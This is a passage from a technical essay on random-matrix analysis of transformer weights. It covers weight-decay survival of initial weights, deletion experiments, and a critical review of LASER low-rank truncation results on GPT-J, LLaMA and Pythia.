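(1 − √(P/N))² and (1 + √(P/N))²

For P/N = 0.1, the edges are 0.47 and 1.73. (J is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its eigenvalues are also its singular values.) The result follows because the table of patterns has independent random entries, as a short proof in *The importance of being empty* (2025) shows. The largest eigenvalue also settles at the upper edge, according to *Hopfield models as generalized random mean field models*, so there is no upper outlier. (Many versions of the model set the diagonal of J to zero. *High-temperature Expansions and Message Passing Algorithms* (2019) accounts for this with a correction of −P/N, which moves the edges in this example to about 0.37 and 1.63.)

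The only noise in J is interference between the memories. If we replaced all 410 patterns with new random ones, the spectrum would barely change, but the network would lose every original memory.

The example is limited because anyone who compared J's histogram with that of a square noise matrix would see immediately that J is not independent noise. Ninety percent of J's eigenvalues are zero, so its spectrum matches the law for the 4096 by 410 table of patterns. The histogram of square noise is a quarter circle with no spike at zero.

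We can avoid this problem by splitting J into two layers. The first has a 410 by 4096 weight matrix whose rows are the patterns divided by √N, so its outputs measure how closely the input resembles each pattern. The second uses the transpose of this matrix to add up the patterns, weighted by those measurements. Together they compute exactly what J does. All 410 singular values of each matrix lie between about 0.68 and 1.32, as they would for noise of the same shape, with no extra zeros and no clear outliers. The directions look random too, so the Porter–Thomas test would probably not detect anything either. Yet the bulk holds all the stored patterns, and deleting it would erase them.

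The patterns in this artificial memory are unrelated to one another, but real data share structure, which tends to produce outliers. Agliari and colleagues also consider networks that store several corrupted copies of each underlying pattern. When the total number of copies is smaller than N, a few large eigenvalues, evidently one for each underlying pattern, separate from the bulk. This fits results from classifiers trained on wrong labels, where the general rule was in the largest components and the memorized exceptions were in intermediate ones.

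The eigenvectors of J determine which patterns it stores, but the spread of its eigenvalues affects how many patterns the network can retrieve. Agliari and colleagues describe a modified J that keeps the eigenvectors but changes each eigenvalue λ to (1 + τ)λ/(1 + τλ), where τ sets the strength of the modification. As τ grows, all the nonzero eigenvalues approach 1, and the storage limit rises from about 0.14N to N.

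### Random matrices as a null hypothesis

A defender of random matrix methods can reply that these methods don't require the bulk to be pure noise. The Marchenko–Pastur law can serve as a null hypothesis, a baseline for what to expect if a matrix contains only noise. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) uses it this way for a network's activations (the outputs of its layers) rather than its weights.

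Ettori's compression method keeps the activation directions whose eigenvalues lie above the baseline's upper edge, then retrains the smaller network to match the original. It removed about 81 percent of BERT-base's parameters, while average accuracy on three language tasks rose by 1.8 percent. The baseline was useful for choosing what to keep. But as with pruning during training, the weights were adjusted afterward, so the result doesn't show that the discarded directions did nothing.

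A singular value well above the upper edge, after allowing for finite size, is good evidence that a matrix is more than independent noise of a single variance. A good fit to the noise spectrum is weaker evidence, because it only counts against deviations that the test could have detected. If a 4096 by 4096 matrix with s = 0.02 has no outliers, it probably has no isolated learned component much stronger than 1.28, assuming such a component would be independent of the noise. But it could still contain a component of strength 1.15 (t = 0.9 on this scale), or hundreds of weaker components that have only raised the estimate of s.

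For compression, a good fit therefore suggests where to try cutting first, and the engineer can then measure how much the cut reduces the network's performance. A researcher who wants to know whether the bulk has a function has to run the same test.

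## Is the bulk left over from initialization, and can unlearned weights still be needed?

A bulk that fits the noise spectrum could be the random matrix that training started from. Whether this is possible depends largely on weight decay, which shrinks the starting weights at every step.

### How much of the starting matrix survives

Most large language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the rest of the update. If W₀ is the starting matrix, each step computes

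Wₜ = (1 − ηₜδ)Wₜ₋₁ − ηₜgₜ

Here ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, δ is the decay coefficient, and gₜ is the update direction that Adam computes from recent gradients (the slopes of the training loss with respect to each weight). Over T steps, this rule multiplies W₀ by every factor (1 − ηₜδ) in turn. Each ηₜδ is tiny, so 1 − ηₜδ is almost exactly exp(−ηₜδ), and the fraction of the starting weights that survives is

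exp(−δ(η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T))

Two published models give very different answers. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained their 410-million-parameter model for 143,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. The rate then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, so it averaged about 55 percent of the peak and the learning rates add up to about 23.6. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, lists the decay coefficient as 0.01. The surviving fraction is therefore exp(−0.236), or 0.79. (Biderman and colleagues call the optimizer Adam, so this assumes that its decay works as in AdamW.)

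In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained their 7B model on a trillion tokens (word fragments) in batches of 4 million, which takes about 250,000 steps. The peak learning rate and the shape of the schedule were the same as for Pythia-410M, but the decay coefficient was 0.1. The exponent is about −4.1, so only about 2 percent of the starting weights survive. Most of the difference between the models comes from the decay coefficient, since Pythia-410M would have kept only about 9 percent with a coefficient of 0.1.

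The bulk of LLaMA-7B therefore can't be left over from its initialization. Even if the final weights were only a fifth as large as the initial ones, what remained of the initial weights would hold less than 1 percent of the matrix's energy. So when Dewage and colleagues made deletions that lowered this model's MMLU score, they removed something that training had produced.

### What the updates added in Pythia

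Training updates also contribute to the final matrix, so a surviving fraction of 0.79 doesn't mean that 79 percent of the trained matrix is initialization. Ding measured the typical size of the attention-output weights at the start and end of training in five Pythia models. Combining these sizes with the surviving fractions gives the share of the final energy that the starting weights could still account for.

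| Model | Starting weights that survive decay | Typical attention-output weight, start → end | Survivors' energy relative to final energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 46% | 0.0131 → 0.0186 | 10% |
| Pythia-160M | 62% | 0.0053 → 0.0157 | 4% |
| Pythia-410M | 79% | 0.0023 → 0.0180 | 1% |
| Pythia-1B | 79% | 0.0025 → 0.0188 | 1% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 91% | 0.0022 → 0.0130 | 2% |

In Pythia-410M, these weights grew almost eightfold. Even with no decay, the starting weights would account for less than 2 percent of the final energy.

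Pythia's attention-output matrix is almost entirely accumulated updates, even though it lacks outliers and the shape of its spectrum stayed close to its initial state. Staats and colleagues studied a twin of Pythia-410M, trained on text with the duplicates removed, and concluded that such matrices stay close to their initial random state. They treat agreement with random matrix theory as evidence of randomness, but fitting the noise law to each matrix's own variance hides how much the matrix has grown.

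Ding compared starting and final weights and found that the attention-output and feed-forward matrices had moved far from their starting values and pointed in new directions, so training had not just magnified the starting pattern. Yet the distribution of their individual weights had hardly changed shape. Ding fitted a curve to the middle 80 percent of weight magnitudes in each matrix. Across 12 models from seven families, the curve's shape parameter for a typical feed-forward matrix was between 1.186 and 1.204, while normally distributed starting weights give about 1.20. A matrix's entries, like its singular values, can therefore look random even after training has replaced most of its starting values.

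The feed-forward input matrices of Pythia-410M are more likely to retain noise from initialization than the attention-output matrices, because their starting weights were 7.6 times larger. Weight decay alone would have shrunk those starting weights to a typical size of about 0.014, and the model's feed-forward weights ended at about 0.0195 on average. What remains of the starting weights could therefore account for roughly half of the final energy. In that case, the starting and final matrices should have a cosine similarity of about 0.7, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. Ding describes the similarity in feed-forward matrices as low, so training updates probably cancelled some of the starting weights in addition to the decay.

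### Weights as an average of past updates

The AdamW rule also describes what replaces the starting weights. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, point out that it can be written as

Wₜ = (1 − ηₜδ)Wₜ₋₁ + ηₜδ(−gₜ/δ)

This is an exponential moving average of the rescaled updates −gₜ/δ. At a constant learning rate η, an update made k steps ago counts exp(−k/τ) times as much as the latest one, where τ = 1/(ηδ). *Power Lines* (2025) applies this view to language model pre-training. At the peak learning rate, τ is about 333,000 steps for Pythia-410M, more than twice the length of its training run. For LLaMA-7B, τ is about 33,000 steps, or 13 percent of the run.

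When the learning rate changes, its current value doesn't tell us how much each past update still counts, as *Straight to Zero* (2025) explains. An update made at step t enters the final weights multiplied by

ηₜ exp(−δ(ηₜ₊₁ + … + η_T))

Late updates are small because the learning rate has fallen, while early ones have had longer to decay. In LLaMA-7B, the factor that scales an update's contribution to the final matrix is largest about 60 percent of the way through training, where it is about 13 times its value just after the warm-up. The final matrix is therefore mostly an average of updates from the middle and later parts of training.

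Training can itself add noise to the weights. The optimizer computes each gradient from one batch of text, so the gradient combines a direction that most batches share with a deviation specific to that batch. These deviations partly cancel over many steps, but a random remainder builds up. This remainder doesn't quite match the noise that the Marchenko–Pastur law describes, because gradient noise tends to be larger in the directions that inputs commonly take. This happens because the gradient of a weight matrix on one token is the layer's error signal multiplied by the layer's input.

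### How much of the growth could be noise

Ding (2026), in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, tried to measure what makes the weights grow. He trained a small model with the Pythia-70M design for 20,000 steps and recorded the optimizer's internal values. Leaving out negligible terms, one step changes a matrix's energy by

−2η⟨W, g⟩ + η²‖g‖² − 2ηδ‖W‖²

where ⟨W, g⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖·‖² is the energy. The first term, alignment, is positive when the update points the same way as the existing weights. The second, injection, is the energy of the update itself, and the third is the loss to decay. During the first 5,000 steps, alignment made up 88 to 94 percent of the total size of the three terms and injection only about 4 percent. By the end, alignment and decay had almost balanced.

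Because of Adam's momentum, gradient noise could produce nearly all of the alignment that Ding measures during the growth phase. Ding instead interprets alignment as the learning signal and injection as the noise, which would mean that noise contributes very little. With momentum, each update is a running average of gradients that keeps 90 percent of its previous value, so one batch's noise appears in many consecutive updates. The first of these moves the weights in some direction, and the later ones push them further the same way, which counts as alignment. If the gradients were independent noise with no learning signal, alignment would be 2β/(1 − β) times injection, where β is the share kept at each step. For β = 0.9, that ratio is 18, and Ding's measurements during the growth phase give a ratio of about 20.

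The size of the weights is also consistent with noise. If every gradient were independent noise, each step would add about η² to the mean squared weight. Starting from Ding's measurement at step 250 and allowing for decay, this predicts a root-mean-square weight of 0.068 at step 5,000 and 0.086 at the end. Ding measured 0.066 and 0.087. (The prediction is about a fifth too high at step 1,250.)

This doesn't mean that the model learned little, because a learned component can have little energy and still control the output. The calculation also fails for the actual Pythia-410M, where it predicts about 0.063 but the attention-output weights ended at about 0.02. Successive updates in that model must have partly cancelled, possibly because its batches were about 170 times larger than Ding's. We therefore have to measure how much gradient noise a bulk contains for each model, and can't infer it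 from the fact that training built the bulk.

### Deleting weights that learned nothing

In an appendix, Staats and colleagues tested whether networks can need weights that have learned little or nothing.

They first trained two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, each with three hidden layers of 512 units. One trained normally and reached 53 percent accuracy on test images. For the other, they multiplied the final class scores by 15 and divided the loss by 15². Tiny changes to the weights could then change the predictions a lot, so the weights stayed close to their random starting values. Researchers call this lazy training. The lazy network reached 44 percent accuracy.

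Deleting the smallest 20 percent of the singular values hardly changed the normal network's accuracy but significantly reduced the lazy network's. The lazy network continued to lose a larger share of its accuracy than the normal network until about 90 percent of the singular values were gone and both networks were close to guessing.

The deletion may have damaged the lazy network by removing random weights that its later layers relied on, or by destroying the small learned changes mixed in with them. Lazy training could also have made the network unusually fragile. Before the multiplication, its class scores needed to differ by only about a fifteenth as much as a normal network's, so a disturbance that a normal network would tolerate could change its top-ranked class.

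Their other experiment is cleaner. They trained two networks with hidden layers of 512, 512, 256 and 256 units, but froze the first two layers of one network at their random starting values, so those layers could not contain anything learned. The partly frozen network reached 46 percent accuracy and the fully trained one 53.5 percent. Staats and colleagues then deleted singular values from the first two layers of each network until 80 percent of their sum was gone. The partly frozen network fell to 10 percent, the accuracy of random guessing on CIFAR-10, while the fully trained one still reached 50 percent.

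The edit was large. In a 512 by 512 noise matrix, deleting the smallest singular values first until 80 percent of their sum is gone would leave about 49 of the 512 components, with 30 percent of the energy. In a trained matrix, a few large outliers usually make up more of the sum, so the same rule would leave even fewer components. The trained network still did well, presumably because those few components produced most of the output that the later layers used.

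### Why random weights can become necessary

Each unit in the frozen first layer computes a random mixture of the pixel values. The mixtures aren't designed to detect anything, but hundreds of them together preserve a lot of information about the image. Later layers learn which combinations of these mixtures distinguish a cat from a truck.

Deleting components changes every mixture. If 30 percent of the energy remains, a unit's new response to inputs spread evenly over all directions correlates with its old response at only about √0.30, or 0.55. The second frozen layer receives these altered responses and distorts them further. The trained layers then combine the distorted responses using weights they learned for the old ones.

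In the fully trained network, the first two layers could also adjust. Training could concentrate the useful information in a few strong components and make the later layers depend mainly on those. Staats and colleagues conclude that layers after a barely trained matrix can depend on small details of its output, which compression may destroy. They also conclude that strong learning seems to make a network more robust.

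The frozen network's later layers depend on the frozen weights, so the independence assumption behind Berlyand and colleagues' theorem fails there. If a similar dependence forms around accumulated gradient noise, it could matter in models such as LLaMA-7B, where almost none of the initialization survives. The noise would have to stay stable long enough for other layers to adapt, which is possible when the moving average covers tens of thousands of steps. But the frozen-layer test doesn't address this case, and Staats and colleagues ran it only on small classifiers. In Pythia, they found that the attention-output matrices, which look the most random, were less sensitive to deletion than the other types.

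### Redrawing the weights at random

A different random draw for the frozen layers would presumably have worked about as well if the later layers had trained on it. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to trained layers. It models each unit's incoming weights as a random draw from a distribution shaped by training. In the Gaussian version, the distribution is a bell curve in many dimensions whose covariance describes how strongly the weights vary in each input direction.

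For a matrix W with m rows, one row per unit, and average weights near zero, the covariance is

C = WᵀW/m = (σ₁²v₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂²v₂v₂ᵀ + …)/m

C contains the singular values and the input directions but not the output directions. To redraw the layer, we multiply a new matrix of independent normal random numbers by the square root of C. The new layer responds to the same input directions about as strongly, but distributes them over its units in a new random way.

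The network can still compute nearly the same function because later layers use many units together. The similarity between two inputs after the layer is an average over all its units, and in a wide layer this average depends almost entirely on C. Different draws therefore give nearly the same similarities between inputs, even though the individual units respond differently. The next layer's weights must be rotated to match the new draw. Otherwise, they would still be fitted to the old one, as the frozen network's later layers were.

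According to Guth and colleagues, the covariances completely determine the output of such a network. Their eigenvectors (the input directions v) are the learned features, while the weights of individual units are random. The covariances are typically low-rank, so each layer uses relatively few input directions and spreads them over many random units. A component with a learned input direction can therefore be necessary even if its output direction is random and, when tested alone, indistinguishable from noise.

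Guth and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian model seems too restrictive to describe all trained networks. They show that it can hold approximately for architectures that build in prior information and restrict which weights are learned. Most transformers aren't restricted in this way, so the result may not apply to them.

Networks that do fit the model would work about as well with a new random draw of the weights, provided it had the same covariance and the next layer matched it. Truncation, which deletes the random-looking components, changes the covariance by making the layer completely insensitive to some input directions. It also leaves the next layer fitted to the old outputs. A network can therefore fail after truncation even if the particular random values it lost were replaceable.

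## Why does deleting small components sometimes improve a language model?

Deleting most of the components of one weight matrix, starting with the smallest, makes some language models answer more questions correctly, with no further training. This is surprising because later layers can come to depend on weights that learned nothing, so we might expect deleting them to do harm or have no effect. Filtering also improved classifiers trained with wrong labels, but nobody had deliberately added errors to these language models' training data.

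Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, described the effect and named their method layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER.

### How LASER works

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward part has an input matrix and an output matrix. LASER edits a single matrix:

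1. Choose a type of matrix, such as the feed-forward input matrix.
2. Choose a layer.
3. Choose what fraction of the components to keep, and truncate the matrix to that fraction.
4. Measure the edited model's accuracy on 20 percent of a dataset.
5. Restore the matrix, try the other combinations in the same way, and select the one with the highest accuracy.
6. Report that combination's accuracy on the remaining 80 percent.

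Sharma and colleagues first tried truncating every type of matrix in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Removing most of the components from the attention matrices changed little. Truncating the feed-forward matrices hurt performance in early layers but improved it in late ones, from about layer 20 of 28. They therefore searched only the feed-forward matrices in most of their other experiments. GPT-J has two of these matrices in each layer, so testing eight fractions between 90 percent and 1 percent gives 448 possible edits.

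The final accuracy comes from examples the search didn't use, so it isn't just the luckiest of 448 results. But the search needs correct answers from the same task, and it selects a different edit for each task. LASER is therefore a light form of task-specific tuning, even though it trains no weights.

### The gains and where they occurred

Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-J, LLaMA-2-7B and RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words. The table shows percent accuracy before and after the selected edit. The brackets show the share of components kept.

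| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 17.3 → 19.3 (80%) | 13.1 → 24.0 (1%) | 35.6 → 37.6 (5%) |
| WikidataQA (facts) | 28.0 → 30.7 (40%) | 51.8 → 65.9 (1%) | 59.5 → 62.0 (1%) |
| HotPotQA (harder questions) | 6.1 → 6.7 (40%) | 19.6 → 19.5 (10%) | 16.5 → 17.2 (20%) |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 50.0 → 52.3 (40%) | 50.2 → 56.2 (1%) | 59.3 → 64.5 (20%) |
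| TruthfulQA (true or false answers) | 56.2 → 56.2 (1%) | 54.9 → 55.6 (80%) | 50.5 → 56.2 (5%) |
| Epistemic Reasoning (does a conclusion follow?) | 37.1 → 41.8 (40%) | 37.1 → 38.3 (1%) | 44.8 → 63.4 (1%) |
| Bios Gender (gender from a biography) | 87.5 → 93.7 (90%) | 70.9 → 97.5 (1%) | 75.5 → 88.4 (1%) |
| Bios Profession (job from a biography) | 64.5 → 72.5 (90%) | 75.6 → 82.1 (1%) | 85.0 → 86.7 (40%) |

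Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases, though often by only a point or two. For GPT-J on CounterFact, the selected edit reduced the last layer's feed-forward input matrix to about 40 of its 4,096 components. A search that combined edits in several layers raised accuracy further, to 29.2 percent.

The CounterFact gains came mostly from rare facts. GPT-J's training text, the Pile, is public, so Sharma and colleagues could count how many passages mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. The edit helped most where there were few such passages. Part of this pattern is expected, because models already tend to answer questions about common facts correctly, which leaves fewer errors for an edit to correct. The edit also made the model more consistent. Among questions it had already answered correctly, the share for which it got every rewording right rose by about 25 percentage points.

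The deletions made GPT-J slightly worse at ordinary text prediction. Its perplexity on the Pile rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after edits to the input matrices and to 4.9 after edits to the output matrices. The deleted components therefore helped with the task GPT-J was trained on, even though removing them raised its score on CounterFact.

### What the deleted components contribute

Sharma and colleagues also made the opposite edit, keeping only the small components of the matrix they had truncated. They tested this version of GPT-J on the questions that the model had answered correctly only after truncation. It gave either very common words, such as "the" and "of", or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language when asked for somebody's native language. With the full matrix, the model had mostly answered these questions with common words.

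One suggested explanation is that the matrix holds several conflicting responses. The large components push the output towards the correct answer, the small ones push it towards a wrong answer or a common word, and the combination produces a common word. On this account, the small components hold learned content, because statistical noise would push the output towards arbitrary words, not specifically towards languages when the question is about a language.

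The rest of GPT-J was still running during the experiment, which weakens the evidence. The earlier layers could have supplied the type of answer by themselves, so the wrong languages may not have come from the small components. The researchers also looked only at questions that the model answered correctly after truncation but not before, and on those questions the deleted components must have worked against the correct answer. Measuring what happens to the common words when the components are removed gives more direct evidence.

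### Common words that compete with the answer

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) gave Pythia-1B the words "Madrid is located in" and recorded the probability of each possible next word.

| Next word | Full model | After LASER |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 49.9% | 2.7% |
| "Spain" | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| "a" | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| "southern" | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| "northern" | 2.1% | 4.6% |

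"The" and "a" lost nearly all their probability, while the words with more content gained. The removed components had evidently been raising the scores of those two words specifically.

Chen and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of prediction. A distributional association depends only on the last word. For example, the word after "in" is often "the". In-context reasoning combines information from several places in the text, such as "Madrid" and "located". They propose that feed-forward layers tend to learn the associations while attention handles the context. Truncating a feed-forward layer would then weaken the association, making the model more likely to predict the answer from the context.

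They tested this idea on a small artificial task. In each sequence, a trigger symbol appears several times, followed each time by either that sequence's target symbol or a noise symbol that is the same in all sequences. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next symbol. The target varies between sequences, so the model must find it in the context, but it can learn that the noise symbol often follows the trigger without using the context.

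In training, the noise symbol followed the trigger half the time, so a two-layer transformer learned to predict it with a probability of about one half. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the model predicted the correct target with a probability of about 98 percent. The second attention layer had learned to attend only to places where the target, rather than the noise symbol, followed the trigger.

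They also give a mathematical reason why the feed-forward layer learns the association first. At the end of every sequence, this layer receives the trigger as input, so every training example pushes the same weights in a consistent direction. Attention initially averages over the whole context, which dilutes the signal. In a simplified model with N ordinary symbols and a noise probability of α, one training step raises the noise symbol's score, relative to the best alternative, by about

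feed-forward layer: ηα
attention layer: ηα/N

where η is the learning rate of the layer in question. The feed-forward signal stands out from sampling error after relatively few examples, while attention needs a number roughly proportional to N. Once the feed-forward layer has learned the association, the next update makes attention favour the places where the target follows the trigger.

According to an appendix to the paper, the argument about attention requires the noise symbol to be rarer in the context than the other symbols, and the result reverses if it is more common. In English, "the" is more common than almost any word it competes with, so the argument may not apply to real text.

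The same order of learning appears in at least one language model, Pythia-1B. Between about 10 and 1,000 training steps, the model consistently predicted "the" in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". It began to prefer the correct name after about 2,000 steps, and LASER started to help at around the same time. At step 14,000, the correct name was 2.3 times as likely as "the" in the full model and 12.3 times as likely after LASER, averaged over 100 such sentences.

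### How an association can end up in a small component

In the artificial task, the association is in the feed-forward layer, but this doesn't explain why it would be in that layer's small components. In the simplified model, the first update makes the link from the trigger to the noise symbol the strongest component of the feed-forward matrix, so truncation would delete it last. Chen and colleagues removed the whole layer, which removes the association regardless of which components hold it.

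They give a separate result for models without feed-forward layers, where a single matrix has to store both kinds of prediction. Suppose there are two inputs and three outputs: output 1, output 2 and the noise symbol. Input 1 should usually give output 1, sometimes noise, and never output 2. Input 2 should usually give output 2, sometimes noise, and never output 1. If the symbols' vectors are perpendicular and the weights start at zero, the scores for the three outputs approach

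input 1: (a, −2a, a)
input 2: (−2a, a, a)

apart from fixed offsets, where a keeps growing during training.

This table of scores has two components. One distinguishes the two inputs and has a singular value of 3a. The other raises the noise symbol's score for both inputs and has a singular value of √3·a, or about 1.7a. Deleting the smaller one leaves

input 1: (1.5a, −1.5a, 0)
input 2: (−1.5a, 1.5a, 0)

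The correct output now has the highest score, by a margin that grows with a. Chen and colleagues prove that the full matrix gives the noise symbol with probability α no matter how long training lasts, while the truncated matrix gives it with a probability that falls towards zero.

Truncation here deletes the smaller of two learned components, which is smaller because it has less to distinguish. The matrix contains no statistical noise, so the example shows that truncation can improve a matrix's test performance without denoising it in the Marchenko–Pastur sense.

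### How much of the gain is better knowledge?

The competing-associations account also gives reason to doubt how much LASER improves a model. Given "Madrid is located in", the full Pythia-1B continues with "the north of Spain", so it can produce "Spain", but not as the next token. Sharma and colleagues scored GPT-J on CounterFact by the next token alone, which would count such an answer as wrong. Some of the rise from 13.1 to 24.0 percent may therefore come from the model giving answers sooner, rather than producing facts it couldn't produce before. Chen and colleagues point out that a better prompt can have the same effect. After "Madrid is located in the country of", the unedited model predicts "Spain".

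They also tested newer models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with one to eight worked examples in the prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after LASER.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
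| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

After the deletion, all three models improved when the prompt had one or two examples and got worse when it had four or eight. Perhaps several examples already steer the model away from generic continuations, so the deletion only removes something useful. Apart from Phi-3's 10-point gain with one example, the improvements are small for a test of 1,319 problems, where sampling error alone is a little over a point.

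On tasks with two possible answers, an edit can raise accuracy just by changing which answer the model gives more often. RoBERTa and GPT-J both started at 37.1 percent on Epistemic Reasoning, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that both chose the same option on nearly every question. A model that always chose the other option would score 62.9 percent, and LLaMA-2-7B reached 63.4 percent after LASER. Its gain of almost 19 points could therefore involve very little reasoning. TruthfulQA may be a similar case, since RoBERTa scored 56.2 percent before and after the edit and LLaMA-2-7B rose to the same score.

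In 6 of the 24 cases, the loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer) got worse. GPT-J's accuracy on Bios Gender rose from 70.9 to 97.5 percent, the largest gain in the table, but its loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20, which means the typical probability of the correct word fell from about 2.1 to 1.5 percent. Accuracy depended only on whether the model gave "male" or "female" the higher probability. The edit evidently corrected that comparison, which is useful to somebody who needs the classification.

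### Is LASER a test of the bulk?

Many of the edits delete far more than the bulk. GPT-J's feed-forward input matrix is 4,096 by 16,384, so it can have outliers both above and below the bulk. Keeping 1 percent of the components leaves only about the 40 strongest upper outliers and deletes the other upper outliers, the whole bulk, and any lower outliers. One percent was the smallest fraction in the search, and 10 of the 24 selected edits used it.

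GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact also kept rising as the deletion extended past the bulk to larger components, and it dipped only when 99.95 percent of the components were deleted, leaving about two. This suggests that the bulk was not the only source of the trouble. Sharma and colleagues found that even removing a layer completely could be better than keeping its matrix intact, although truncation was better still. On this test, most of what the layer added was unhelpful, including some of its strong components.

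The two edits to RoBERTa on the biography tasks test small components more closely, because each deleted only the smallest tenth of a matrix's components. Accuracy rose by 6 points on gender and 8 on profession. But the matrices are 768 by 3,072, so each edit deleted 77 components, which would have included any lower outliers first. Loss also got worse on both tasks, rising from 4.91 to 6.44 on profession.

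LASER also lacks a matched control, such as deleting the same amount of energy in random directions of the same matrix. In the closest experiment, Sharma and colleagues set the smallest individual weights of one matrix to zero, ignoring its singular values. This gave GPT-J a similar improvement on CounterFact, again in the late feed-forward layers. The gain may therefore come from weakening a late layer in general, rather than from removing the directions with small singular values in particular.

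In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) deleted components from the bottom of the spectrum as one of their controls. They worked with newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and used only the weights to choose which layers to edit, before running any benchmark. The deletions appeared to bring a small gain, but only when they also enlarged the remaining components to restore the matrix's energy, so they don't credit the gain to the deletion. This suggests that the earlier gains from LASER aren't a general benefit of removing small components. It doesn't contradict those gains, because LASER searched for the best edit for each task and this experiment didn't.

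### Later versions and newer models

Most direct extensions of LASER have used the same models as the original paper. *TensorLLM* (2025) compresses the attention weights of one layer at a time in RoBERTa, GPT-J and LLaMA-2. It reports better accuracy on four datasets and finds that its method also works when combined with LASER.

Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, looked for a faster search. Sharma is one of the authors, so this isn't an independent repeat, and it covers only GPT-J and RoBERTa. The method estimates how the loss would change if each singular value changed slightly. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix, the estimate for component i is uᵢᵀGvᵢ. The method then tries truncation only in the few matrices that this score selects. (The paper recommends deleting components whose score is negative. By the formula, though,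 a negative score means that strengthening the component would lower the loss, so it is unclear what the score identifies.)

Their results show that the selected edit can depend heavily on the search examples. GPT-J's accuracy on Epistemic Reasoning was 38.3 percent with the original search, which used 20 percent of the dataset. It was 62.6 percent when the search used only 100 random examples, close to the 62.9 percent a model would get by always giving the more common answer. On FEVER, the smaller search removed nearly all of the gain, leaving accuracy at 50.4 percent instead of 56.2. Sreeram and colleagues think 100 examples can often be enough because LASER mainly adapts a model to the format of the prompts and answers. This interpretation fits both the common-word account and the results on two-answer tasks.

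These gains also depend on editing very little of the model. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) includes a baseline that compresses a whole model at a fixed rate. With 90 percent of the parameters left, LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on open factual questions fell from 26.0 to 3.4 percent, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 29.0 to 3.1 percent. This edit is severe because a square matrix stored as two thinner ones with 90 percent of the parameters keeps only 45 percent of its components. Much lighter deletions can also do damage, depending on the type of matrix. The effect also depends on fine-tuning, according to earlier work reviewed in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026).

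An edit in the opposite direction can improve a model too. Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, changed the singular values of two feed-forward matrices in every layer without deleting any. If g is the geometric mean of a matrix's singular values, their edit replaces each σ with

g(σ/g)^(1+α)

A negative α makes the spectrum more even. At α = −0.15, a component of strength 10g shrinks to 7.1g, and one of strength 0.1g grows to 0.14g. This edit raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 32.4 to 55.1 percent when the prompt asked for an answer without working.

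Luan and colleagues report the best of nine settings on the test problems, but a 23-point gain is too large for that choice to explain. The prompt may explain more of the gain. The same model scores above 70 percent when it writes out its reasoning, so the edited version may sometimes have done so despite the instruction. The result doesn't show that the small components helped, because the edit also weakened the large ones. But if both weakening and strengthening small components can raise a score, a higher score after deletion is poor evidence that the deleted components were noise. Luan and colleagues are similarly cautious about LASER. They suggest that it may suppress competing associations, and don't treat it as proof that reasoning takes place only in the large components.

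## What happens when parts of the spectrum are deleted from transformers?

LASER searches for the edit to one matrix that most improves performance on a particular task. To learn which parts of the spectrum a transformer relies on, researchers instead delete the same part from many matrices at once and measure how much worse the model performs.

Deletion experiments usually compare types of weight matrix. In each attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which positions in the text attend to which others, the value matrix determines what information moves between them, and the attention-output matrix passes that information to the rest of the network. Of the two feed-forward matrices, the up-projection lengthens the list of numbers representing each position, usually fourfold, and the down-projection shortens it again.

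### Directions that match the activations

Before deleting anything, Staats and colleagues looked for signs of learning in trained BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B models. They reasoned that if training has shaped a component, its input direction may line up with a direction in which the layer's real inputs vary.

They ran text through each model, recorded the inputs x to a layer, and computed the covariance matrix

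F = average of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ

where x̄ is the mean input. The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions f₁, f₂ and so on, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs along its direction. A component's overlap is the largest product v·f between its input direction v and any of these eigenvectors. An overlap of 1 means that v coincides with one of them.

Some overlap occurs by chance. BERT's inputs have 768 dimensions, so a random v has a dot product of about 1/√768, or 0.036, with a typical eigenvector. Its largest dot product with any of the 768 eigenvectors is about √(2 ln 768 / 768), or 0.13.

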